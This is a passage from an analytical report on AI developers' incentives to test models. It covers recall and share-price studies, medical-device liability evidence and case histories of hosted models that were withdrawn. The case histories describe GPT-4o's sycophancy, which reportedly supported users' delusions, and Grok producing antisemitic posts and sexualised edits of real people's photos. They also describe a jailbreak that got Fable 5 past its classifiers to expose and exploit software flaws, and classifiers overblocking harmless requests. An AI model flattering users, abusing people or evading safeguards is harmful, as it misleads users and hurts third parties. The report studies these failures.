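The welfare estimate is even less certain, because it depends on assumptions about demand and how quickly extra care becomes expensive. With a different cost of effort, welfare could be close to the best level. Recalls may also become less frequent because companies find the obvious defects first. The share price may fall by more than the direct cost because investors expect more recalls to follow, rather than because customers have lost trust.

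Jovanovic proposes a tax of more than half of a company's average value at each recall, along with a small regular subsidy so that companies still enter the market. A company could achieve the same result by promising customers much more than full compensation for a defect. An AI developer that had to pay a tax on recalls might leave a faulty model running, so the tax would have to depend on the fault and not on the decision to withdraw the model. Jovanovic notes that carmakers may disclose faults to avoid lawsuits, but companies in the paper's economic model cannot hide faults.

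### When the victims are not customers

All of these recalls concern products that could harm the people who bought or used them. Customers who fear for their own safety will switch to another company, but they have less reason to leave when a company harms strangers.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke environmental laws. According to a summary of the same title by the investor Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and knew the fines for 148 of them. The companies lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, so little or none of it could be attributed to reputation. An earlier version of the research, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* by Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), reached the same conclusion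 and added that the penalties were highly variable and hard to predict.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed its findings. In more recent data, share prices fell less, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant. This is stronger support than any of the car studies has received, although Wehrly also worked on the original paper.

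Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that British financial firms punished for misconduct lost nearly nine times the amount of the fine in market value. The reputational losses occurred only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, not when it hurt third parties.

This difference could distort what AI developers test for. Suppose a model may have two faults, each of which would do $100 million of harm. The first would make the model give wrong answers to business customers, who would then cancel contracts worth $60 million to the developer. The second would let fraudsters use the model to rob strangers, and would cost the developer $10 million in fines and damages. For each fault, a round of tests costs $20 million and has an even chance of preventing the harm. Each round would therefore prevent $50 million of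 expected harm. The first would save the developer an expected $30 million and the second only $5 million, so the developer would test only for wrong answers.

Misuse of AI may carry a larger reputational penalty than pollution does, because an AI developer sells the product that did the damage, while many polluters sell goods with no visible connection to their pollution. For example, a bank may stop using a developer's model after criminals use it to attack other banks, because it fears being attacked next or does not want the association. Still, the environmental studies give no reason to rely on a larger penalty, and they suggest that fines and damages must provide most of the incentive to prevent harm when the victims are outsiders.

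The problem could be worse for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away has fewer paying customers to lose and can point out that somebody else removed the safeguards. No event study has tested this.

### Share prices after AI failures

The best-known share-price reactions to AI failures involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope. A year later, Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 percent the following Monday.

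Both losses were far larger than the cost of correcting the fault or the harm to the public. Investors were probably less worried about the errors than about signs that Google was falling behind in AI. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before the Bard mistake became news. A developer can therefore lose far more than the public does when a fault is embarrassing and visible to everyone. This may encourage developers to test more for embarrassing answers than for dangerous ones.

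Few systematic studies of AI failures exist, and they cover companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined five American firms and found an average short-term loss of 21.04 percent and a fall of 0.13 percent across the financial industry over three days. The firms' average loss is more than 30 times the average for car recalls, but with only five firms, a single collapse could account for most of it. The firms with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than other firms, so some may have been in trouble anyway.

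Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, had a much larger sample but studied expected rather than actual failures. They looked at American companies outside the technology industry around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which made investors more aware of both the promise and the dangers of AI. They used each company's existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating to measure how well it managed social risks. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies lost 2.9 percent relative to normal, while shares in the best-rated fifth gained about 1 percent.

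The link was stronger for companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from ratings for social matters such as data privacy. The prices of options that pay out after a very large fall in a share price also rose more for companies that managed social risks badly. Analysts' profit forecasts did not change differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for the risk of a rare but serious AI failure. The same pattern appeared when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Investors learned little from his removal about what AI could do, but it raised doubts about how safely companies would manage it.

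The second event makes it less likely that the first result was a coincidence, but two dates are few, and ESG ratings may reflect other differences between companies. If the interpretation is right, businesses have a financial reason to manage AI risks well, and they might prefer models that a developer has tested thoroughly. This preference would indirectly reward the developer, provided customers could tell good testing from bad.

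Cyberattacks resemble some AI failures and are much more numerous, so researchers may hope to learn more from them. Early studies generally found significant losses in share value. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined attacks from 2012 to 2022 and found no significant effect across the market after correcting for share prices becoming more erratic around such news and for different companies' shares moving together. Any future study of AI failures will need the same corrections, especially if several companies use the same faulty model and their shares fall on the same day.

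AI news also affects many companies at once, which makes it harder to estimate a normal return. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. Suppose Intel falls by 3 percent and an index of other chipmakers rises by 1 percent only because investors expect them to win Intel's customers. Comparing Intel with the index gives an abnormal loss of 4 percent, although the news reduced Intel's value by only 3 percent. If investors instead lose confidence in the whole industry and the index falls by 2 percent, the same comparison gives a loss of only 1 percent. Brattle adds that AI announcements can also move shares in other industries, such as publishing and legal software.

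### What share prices miss

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they made many of their most important releases, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted to the GPT-4o rollback or the suspension of Fable 5. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but AI models are only part of their business. A fault that costs a $3 trillion company $3 billion would lower its value by 0.1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

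In older industries too, share-price studies cannot include private companies. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* reports that, in research that AXA XL describes, publicly traded companies accounted for only 163 of more than 1,200 American meat recalls, though for 43 percent of the meat by weight. Small private companies may have less of a reputation to lose.

Event studies also cover only faults that became public. Many failures are reported. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including impersonation and the unauthorised use of people's voices, where the victim may never have dealt with the developer. But a fault that a developer quietly repairs on its own servers has no announcement date, and harm that nobody traces to a model costs its developer nothing. Developers bear the smallest share of the harm in these cases, so the average loss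 after a public failure probably overstates how much they expect to lose from the faults they leave in.

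## Natural experiments with liability and premarket review in medicine

Share prices show what a failure costs a company's owners, but medical devices provide better evidence on whether companies take more care when failure costs them more. US law has several times changed how much testing a type of device needs, or how easily patients can sue its maker, while leaving similar devices under the old rules.

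### How US law treats a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, generally only have to register their factories. Makers of Class II devices, such as X-ray machines, usually have to show that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, are the riskiest and generally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

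A device's class also affects its maker's exposure to lawsuits. Product liability in the US is mostly a matter of state law, but federal law sometimes overrides it (preemption). In the 1990s, preemption protected the makers of many Class II devices because the FDA had reviewed their products, but makers of Class I devices had no such defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims over Class III devices. When the FDA moves a device type to another class, it can therefore change the required testing, the maker's exposure to lawsuits, or both.

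### Less review and more exposure to lawsuits

In 1996 and 1998 the FDA began treating many Class II device types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, as Class I. Their makers no longer needed FDA clearance, but they lost their defence against lawsuits.

In 1996 the FDA chose device types partly by a score based on past deaths and injuries, and it did not disclose the cutoff beforehand. The choice did not depend on whether a device was becoming safer or more dangerous. This makes it more credible that the change in the law caused later differences.

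Rogers compares the reclassified devices with three other groups: devices with similar records before the change, devices that treat similar illnesses at similar risk, and devices that the FDA did not move to Class I until 2019. As an invented example, suppose serious injuries rise from 10 to 12 a year among reclassified devices and from 10 to 20 among comparison devices. Without the new rules, the reclassified devices would probably have reached 20 as well, so the estimated effect is 8 fewer injuries a year, a 40 percent reduction.

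By this method, hospitalisations linked to the reclassified devices were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Deaths were 40 to 70 percent lower, a result Rogers calls suggestive, but there had been only about 0.2 deaths a year per device type before the change. The chance that a device type had at least one new patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled, from about 5 percent.

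As in the invented example, "lower" means lower relative to the comparison devices, so the number of reports need not have fallen. The reclassified device types had averaged 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, and Rogers's preferred estimate is a reduction of 1.77 a year. The estimated reduction can exceed the earlier average only because reports rose steeply among the comparison devices. They rose partly because manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, just as the first reclassifications took effect. If the new reports covered some devices better than others, the estimate could be badly wrong.

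Rogers has several answers to this. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers show the same relative decline, and so do serious events per medical procedure for the 15 device types with data on use. Recalls, which are harder to hide than injuries, stayed close to the comparison group's level for about seven years and then fell to roughly half of it. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is less certain. An earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) put the reduction in hospitalisations at 93 to 97 percent.

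### Which companies became more careful

The theory of limited liability predicts that if fear of lawsuits made these devices safer, the effect should be strongest among companies with the most to lose, and Rogers finds this pattern. Rogers divided publicly traded manufacturers into three groups by assets. Companies in the largest group became more than 150 percent more likely to produce at least one safety-related invention. Smaller companies responded less, and serious injuries from their devices also fell by less. Among small companies, the share of device lawsuits that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply.

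In 2015 the FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 other Class II device types, most of which no longer had any protection from lawsuits. New firms began patenting in these fields even faster than they had after the changes of the 1990s, but hospitalisations, deaths and recalls did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that competition or freedom from paperwork explains the earlier improvement. It also suggests that the light Class II review had done little for the safety of these devices. The injury data end in 2019, however, and some effects may take longer to appear.

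In 1996, the year of the first reclassifications, the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* made it easier for patients to sue over Class II devices. The difference in liability between reclassified devices and those that stayed in Class II may therefore have been smaller than Rogers's account suggests. The contrast between large and small firms is better evidence that liability mattered, although large firms may also have found it easier to pay for improvements.

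### When the FDA required less clinical testing

Rogers's results are less favourable for 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Their makers no longer needed premarket approval but kept their legal protection. In the preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from an average of 0.25. The estimates from the other two comparison groups were about as large but too imprecise to rule out chance. Deaths rose by about 0.9 a year in the preferred comparison, an increase on the edge of statistical significance.

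Some of this increase may reflect greater use. Companies submitted about one new device a year for each type before the change, and about three more a year after it. For six device types, the 2023 version of the paper could adjust for the number of procedures, and Rogers found that the increase in serious events disappeared with this adjustment. The 2025 version links only three of the 12 types to procedures, too few to repeat the test. The study therefore cannot show whether less clinical testing made each use of a device more dangerous.

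It does show that heavy testing has a downside. Later patents cited the patents related to the extra devices two to three times as often as before, which suggests that these devices were not trivial variations. Patients may have waited longer for better products under the old rules. This parallels the earlier example in which a month of tests did users more harm than good.

| Change in the rules | Review before sale | Exposure to lawsuits | Reported harm, compared with similar devices |
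|---|---|---|---|
| Class II to I, 1996 and 1998 | Light review ended | Rose | Hospitalisations 61–71% lower |
| Class II to I, 2015 | Light review ended | Little change | No significant change |
| Class III to II, 12 device types | Full approval replaced by lighter review | Little change | Hospitalisations higher in the preferred comparison |

### Why the age of a product matters

Rogers also finds that the effect on safety depends on how long a type of device has existed. Moving a type from Class III to Class II is predicted to increase the share of reports that involve serious harm if the type is less than about 30 years old, and to decrease it if the type is older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. A likely reason is that companies and regulators gradually learn how a device fails and can write that knowledge into technical standards, so testing each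 new version reveals less.

These ages are rough estimates from straight lines fitted to results for individual device types. With a different measure of harm, the link with age was only marginally significant for moves out of Class III and not significant for moves out of Class II. More importantly, Rogers studied only established device types and says the estimates apply to improvements in existing technologies, not to radically new ones. The FDA had also picked devices it considered relatively safe for their class, so the findings may not apply to the most dangerous established devices.

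### What happens once the lawsuits arrive

Rogers's findings are mainly about the threat of being sued, while *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) looks at actual lawsuits. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched their FDA applications in about 2,000 product categories with 37 mass lawsuits, which combined some 215,000 individual cases. The lawsuits involved 16 of the companies but only 28 of the product categories.

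In a year without litigation, a company had a 37 percent chance of submitting at least one application in a product category where it faced a mass lawsuit at some point. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Other companies selling the same type of device also submitted fewer applications, but the drop was about half as large. Applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended, and they did not fall in the sued companies' other product categories.

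The sued companies' patenting did not decline, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies held new products back partly because lawyers might use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. Rule 407 restricts such evidence in federal courts, but state rules vary, and lawyers may use it for other purposes. Litigation can therefore delay a safer replacement, much as it delays a withdrawal in Ben-Shahar's model.

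The devices that did appear during litigation seem to have been safer. They had fewer reports of injury and death than those introduced before the lawsuits, and serious harm made up a smaller share of all reports. Both improvements were larger for devices introduced after the litigation ended. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, and a device would also look safer if doctors used it less or stopped using it on their sickest patients.

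Companies are not sued at random, so something else could have both attracted lawyers and discouraged new products. To check this, Galasso and Luo used the fact that, between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many problems to an unpublished database. That database received 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public one over the same period. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely. Galasso and Luo used this difference to isolate the effect of litigation and again found that it reduced new applications, by more than in their main estimate.

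The hidden reports also matter for AI, because the developer of a hosted model holds most of the records of what the model has done. If the developer does not have to publish these records, victims and their lawyers may never learn that a problem is widespread, and the threat of lawsuits will do less to encourage testing.

### Removing liability from approved devices

*Riegel v. Medtronic* did nearly the opposite of the changes Rogers studied, removing much of the liability for devices with premarket approval but leaving the testing requirements in place. Galasso and Luo confirm that lawsuits over these devices fell after the 2008 ruling, relative to high-risk Class II devices. Litigation over them was also no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits mostly concerned manufacturing errors, which matter less for new designs.

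Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Companies apparently brought out more high-risk products because they bore less of the legal risk. The increase does not show whether patients gained or lost, or that companies tested each device less thoroughly. Many high-risk devices save lives, and the newly approved ones had all passed the FDA's most demanding review.

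Doctors also changed how they treated patients with medical devices, which Gentry and McMichael interpret as a sign that liability had shifted from manufacturers to doctors. A law that protected AI developers from liability could similarly make hospitals and banks more cautious about using AI models. That would help only if those customers could judge the risks, and they usually know less about a model than its developer does.

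### The case against adding liability to regulation

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits do little to make a widely sold product safer when regulators and informed customers already push its makers toward safety. They estimated that legal and administrative expenses consume about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. The few statistical studies they found, on cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine, did not show that liability had made the products noticeably safer.

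Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman (2010) concluded that if the regulator already demands more safety than the fear of lawsuits would produce, liability raises the prices of medical products without making them safer. As Rogers points out, they found regulation and liability together less efficient than regulation alone, but did not compare liability alone with regulation alone.

These arguments can be reconciled with the device studies. The 1990s reclassifications replaced a light review with exposure to lawsuits, so liability had more room to improve safety than if the FDA had been requiring full clinical trials. Polinsky and Shavell's argument also relies on customers learning about dangers and no longer buying the product. Customers have less reason to do this when an AI model harms other people, so liability could improve safety more in those cases than it does for cars or vaccines.

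### Hurried reviews

Evidence from drug approvals suggests that deadlines can make reviews less reliable. A 1992 law gave the FDA target dates for deciding on new drugs. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals bunched just before those dates, and that drugs approved then later had more withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed the data behind a 2008 study by the same team, but the 2012 study reached the same broad conclusion.

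The companies had finished their main trials before these reviews began, so the results concern how much time reviewers had to judge the evidence, not how much testing was done. Some drugs may also have reached the deadline because they were difficult to review. Still, an AI developer with a fixed launch date could similarly run every planned test but leave its staff too little time to work out what the results mean, especially if the last tests produce something unexpected.

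### Laboratory experiments

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova et al., 2014) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the liability rule and held everything else constant. Participants played firms that could pay to reduce the risk of an accident harming a third party. They invested more under strict liability or negligence than under no liability, and the two rules worked about equally well. But liability made less difference than theory predicted, because many participants paid for safety even when they weren't liable. Firms invested about the same whether or not they could afford to compensate victims fully.

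That last result does not support the idea that limited assets make firms careless. Rogers's evidence should count for more here, because it comes from real companies with a lot of money at stake. A volunteer may also feel personally responsible in a way that shareholders do not. The experiment is more useful as a reason not to assume that a developer will ignore every harm it does not have to pay for.

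Courts may also be harsher on new products than on familiar ones. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment by Kip Viscusi (1999) in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If judges treated AI the same way, a developer could face more liability for a new model than for an older, more dangerous one.

### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

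Liability affected device makers partly because people could usually tell which product had caused an injury. In one report in the FDA's database, a spinal implant broke inside a patient, surgeons operated again, and the company's representative collected the device. By contrast, someone who loses money to an AI-written fraud may not know that a model was involved. If the model is hosted, its developer may have records that a court could examine. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy that leaves no record with the developer, so the threat of lawsuits should be weaker, even setting aside the question of who altered the model.

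The largest AI developers resemble the large device makers in Rogers's study when the harm is modest, such as a customer's loss from a wrong answer, but not when the possible damages exceed everything the developer owns. Smaller developers reach that point at lower damages. For small device makers, Rogers suggests compulsory insurance, one of the remedies Shavell considered.

The biggest difference is how new the product is. ChatGPT is only about four years old, and each new generation of models may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. The medical evidence offers little support for replacing pre-release testing with liability in these conditions. If anything, the increase in reported hospitalisations after the FDA relaxed its Class III requirements is a reason for caution. The evidence better supports adding liability where testing is light and the faults are well understood.

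Years may not be the best measure of experience with AI, however. Rogers uses a device's age as a proxy for how much people know about the ways it fails. A popular chatbot can have more users in a week than many implants have in decades, so developers may learn about its common faults much faster. Heavy use reveals less about rare misuse or about capabilities that older models lacked.

Liability can also affect companies that supply others, as many AI developers do. After a maker of jaw implants filed for bankruptcy, patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold it material. Galasso and Luo describe earlier research which found that large suppliers responded by leaving the market for materials used in permanent implants, and that innovation in those implants fell sharply. The suppliers' possible legal costs far exceeded the profits they expected from these sales. An AI developer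 that earns little from medical customers might likewise stop serving them instead of paying for more tests. If its model were open-weight, it could do little more than forbid medical use in the licence.

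## Case histories of hosted AI models changed or withdrawn after release

The developer of a hosted AI model can change it for every user overnight, which a device maker cannot do with products it has already sold. Several developers have done so after a public failure. Their own accounts describe what they had tested and how long the fault lasted, and in one case outside figures allow a rough estimate of what the correction cost.

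### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had done well on nearly every test before launch. Its scores on the company's standard questions generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced employees who talked to it before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), which nobody explicitly reported as a problem.

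OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured either. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company gave good test results more weight than the unease of a few testers, a decision it later called wrong.

GPT‑4o's flattery probably came from several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One change trained the model to give answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

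A longer A/B test would probably not have helped, because it measured whether users liked the model, and users like flattery. A specific test for sycophancy would have required few resources and might well have revealed the fault. The company also had little commercial incentive to look for it, since a model that pleases people looks like a better product until they notice that it is flattering them.

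Some users had the flattering version for about five days, from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost. It had an earlier version ready, so it probably lost little directly beyond some engineers' time and a delay to the update's other improvements, such as fresher data.

The harm to users is harder to judge, because nobody has measured how often the model led people to make seriously bad decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a hypothetical rate of one in 100,000 would mean that 5,000 people made such a decision before the rollback.

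Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and be willing to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the metrics were good. It also planned to offer some versions to volunteers before general release. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small changes in future. Most of these measures improve testing and need not make it take longer.

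### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a failure that tests of the model alone would probably have missed. Late on July 7 it changed the software that supplies instructions to Grok, its chatbot, which answers posts on the social network X. Grok then began to praise Hitler and make antisemitic remarks. In an apology on July 12, xAI explained that the change had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, so its replies to extremist posts could also be extremist.

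The faulty version ran for 16 hours. xAI stopped Grok from posting text replies while it looked for the cause, then removed the old instructions. The repair was simple, but by then people had copied and shared the posts widely.

xAI had already promised to prevent this sort of accident. In May 2025 an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the chatbot had started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said then that it would stop employees from changing the instructions without review, publish them and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, faulty instructions reached the public again. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, so the second failure does not seem to have slowed it down much.

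### Grok's altered photographs

A failure of Grok's image tools lasted longer and did more obvious harm. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to alter posted photographs with Grok, and many used it to digitally undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check whether the adults had consented or whether the original pictures were already sexualised, so the total somewhat overstates the number of victims.

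At that rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 images. On January 9, 2026, the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse it, but subscribers still could. On January 14, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tried Grok after these changes found that it still produced sexualised pictures of people, even when they told it the person had not consented.

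xAI had technical control over the fault throughout because the image tool ran on its own servers. The company could have switched the tool off completely on the first day and restored it once the new limits worked. It would have lost some use of a popular feature, while the people in the pictures bore nearly all of the harm. The economic models predict too little testing and slow correction in this situation.

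Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened its own on January 26. The Commission asked, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before introducing them, as European law requires of large platforms. A developer without that duty could have launched the same tool without recording what it expected to happen.

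### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but it warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. On the same day, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

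The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem in the month before launch. The company had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

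A manager quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) acknowledged that the filters might block too much at first. She said the company was working on improvements after launch but had wanted to make the model generally accessible, safely, "as soon as we could". Anthropic had therefore tested for dangerous gaps in the filters before release and left overblocking to fix later. This order is reasonable because customers will report overblocking, but criminals won't report the gaps they find.

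#### The government's order

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department issued the order of June 12, which required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to foreigners anywhere. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the department's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

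The Commerce letter restricted who could use the models, relying on export-control law and the risk that foreign military intelligence might use them. In a product-safety recall, by contrast, a regulator normally identifies a defect that endangers users and has the maker offer a repair, replacement or refund. The letter did not tell Anthropic what to repair, and Americans could legally have kept using a model whose safeguards had the same weakness.

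The process was also faster and less open than most recalls. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the order's legal basis, because users of a hosted model never receive its weights or code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

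On June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for about six times as long as it had been on sale.

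#### Whether the order was justified

The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem, which he considered easy to resolve. Bove cites a report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

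Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested eight weaker models on the one example of an exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

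Dozens of security executives took Anthropic's side in an open letter. One of them, Chris Wysopal, points out in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) that defenders use the same abilities to find flaws in their own code, so the order hurt them too. He says the normal response to a bypass is to tell the company and let it repair the safeguards. Some analysts were suspicious of Amazon, which sells rival models, though other reports suggested that it had gone to Anthropic before going to the White House.

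Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because switching off one model does little for public safety if an attacker can get the same help from another. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the comparison's result, but the Commerce letter contained no specific technical details that could rebut it.

Still, the government could not be sure on June 12 what else the method might unlock. A suspension of a few days while experts investigated would have been easier to defend, because Anthropic could restore access but nobody could undo a successful attack. That reasoning weakens with each day the investigation finds nothing worse, and it never justified cutting off American defenders from Mythos 5 for two weeks.

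#### What the suspension cost

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but has since recovered, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to the article's figures as relayed by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Neither source gives a separate figure for sales lost to the suspension.

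Data from Ramp, a company that issues business payment cards, allow a rough estimate of the revenue affected. Fable 5 accounted for 8.0 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in the July breakdown that Willison quotes, and for 11.4 percent in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which covers the model's first month back and a somewhat more technical group of businesses. If its share of Anthropic's total revenue in June would have been the same, Fable 5 would have earned between about $200 million and $390 million in the 19 days it was unavailable.

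| Assumed annualised revenue | Sales over 19 days if Fable 5's share is 8.0% | Sales over 19 days if its share is 11.4% |
|---|---|---|
| $47 billion (May) | $196 million | $279 million |
| $65 billion (July) | $271 million | $386 million |

Anthropic probably lost much less than this, because customers could switch to its other models. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout and still accounted for 28 percent of spending in July. The estimate could also be wrong if Ramp's customers are not typical, or if demand for Fable 5 just after launch differed much from demand in July.

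Roughly estimated from the same figures, 19 more days of testing before launch would have cost far more in delayed sales than the 20 million dollars a month in the earlier invented example, even if three quarters of the spending had moved to Opus. When delay costs that much, longer testing pays off only if the developer expects a very expensive failure. But a planned delay is cheaper than a suspension in one respect, because no customer has yet built anything on the model.

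There is no sign that many businesses left Anthropic. Ramp found that 43.5 percent of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. Businesses did use Fable 5 less than Ramp had expected, but Ramp attributes this to the model's price, about twice that of OpenAI's competing model. Growth might still have been faster without the interruption.

Investors seem to have worried mainly about another such order. After the order, FutureSearch kept its median forecast of Anthropic's revenue but lowered its estimate of the chance that the company would go public before late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic priced the offering on November 18, 2026, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that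 similar orders could seriously damage its reputation. Its separate warning about material revenue losses referred to government actions in February, not to the suspension.

The suspension burdened customers in ways that Anthropic's revenue does not show. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies that had built the model into their software might face interruptions and need to check a replacement against their own rules before using it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the loss weakened foreign allies' cyber capabilities.

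#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users still face small interruptions. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help with the tests. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report new bypasses and began setting up a team to monitor these reports around the clock.

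The company, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the method. An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute, which was mostly about whether Fable 5 had given anyone an ability they could not get elsewhere.

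The order may have made other developers more cautious. Mayer Brown notes that on June 26 another company, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners. This increases testing before general release, but the company did it out of fear of a government order, and nobody has shown that either company's model had done harm.

### The protests over GPT-4o's retirement

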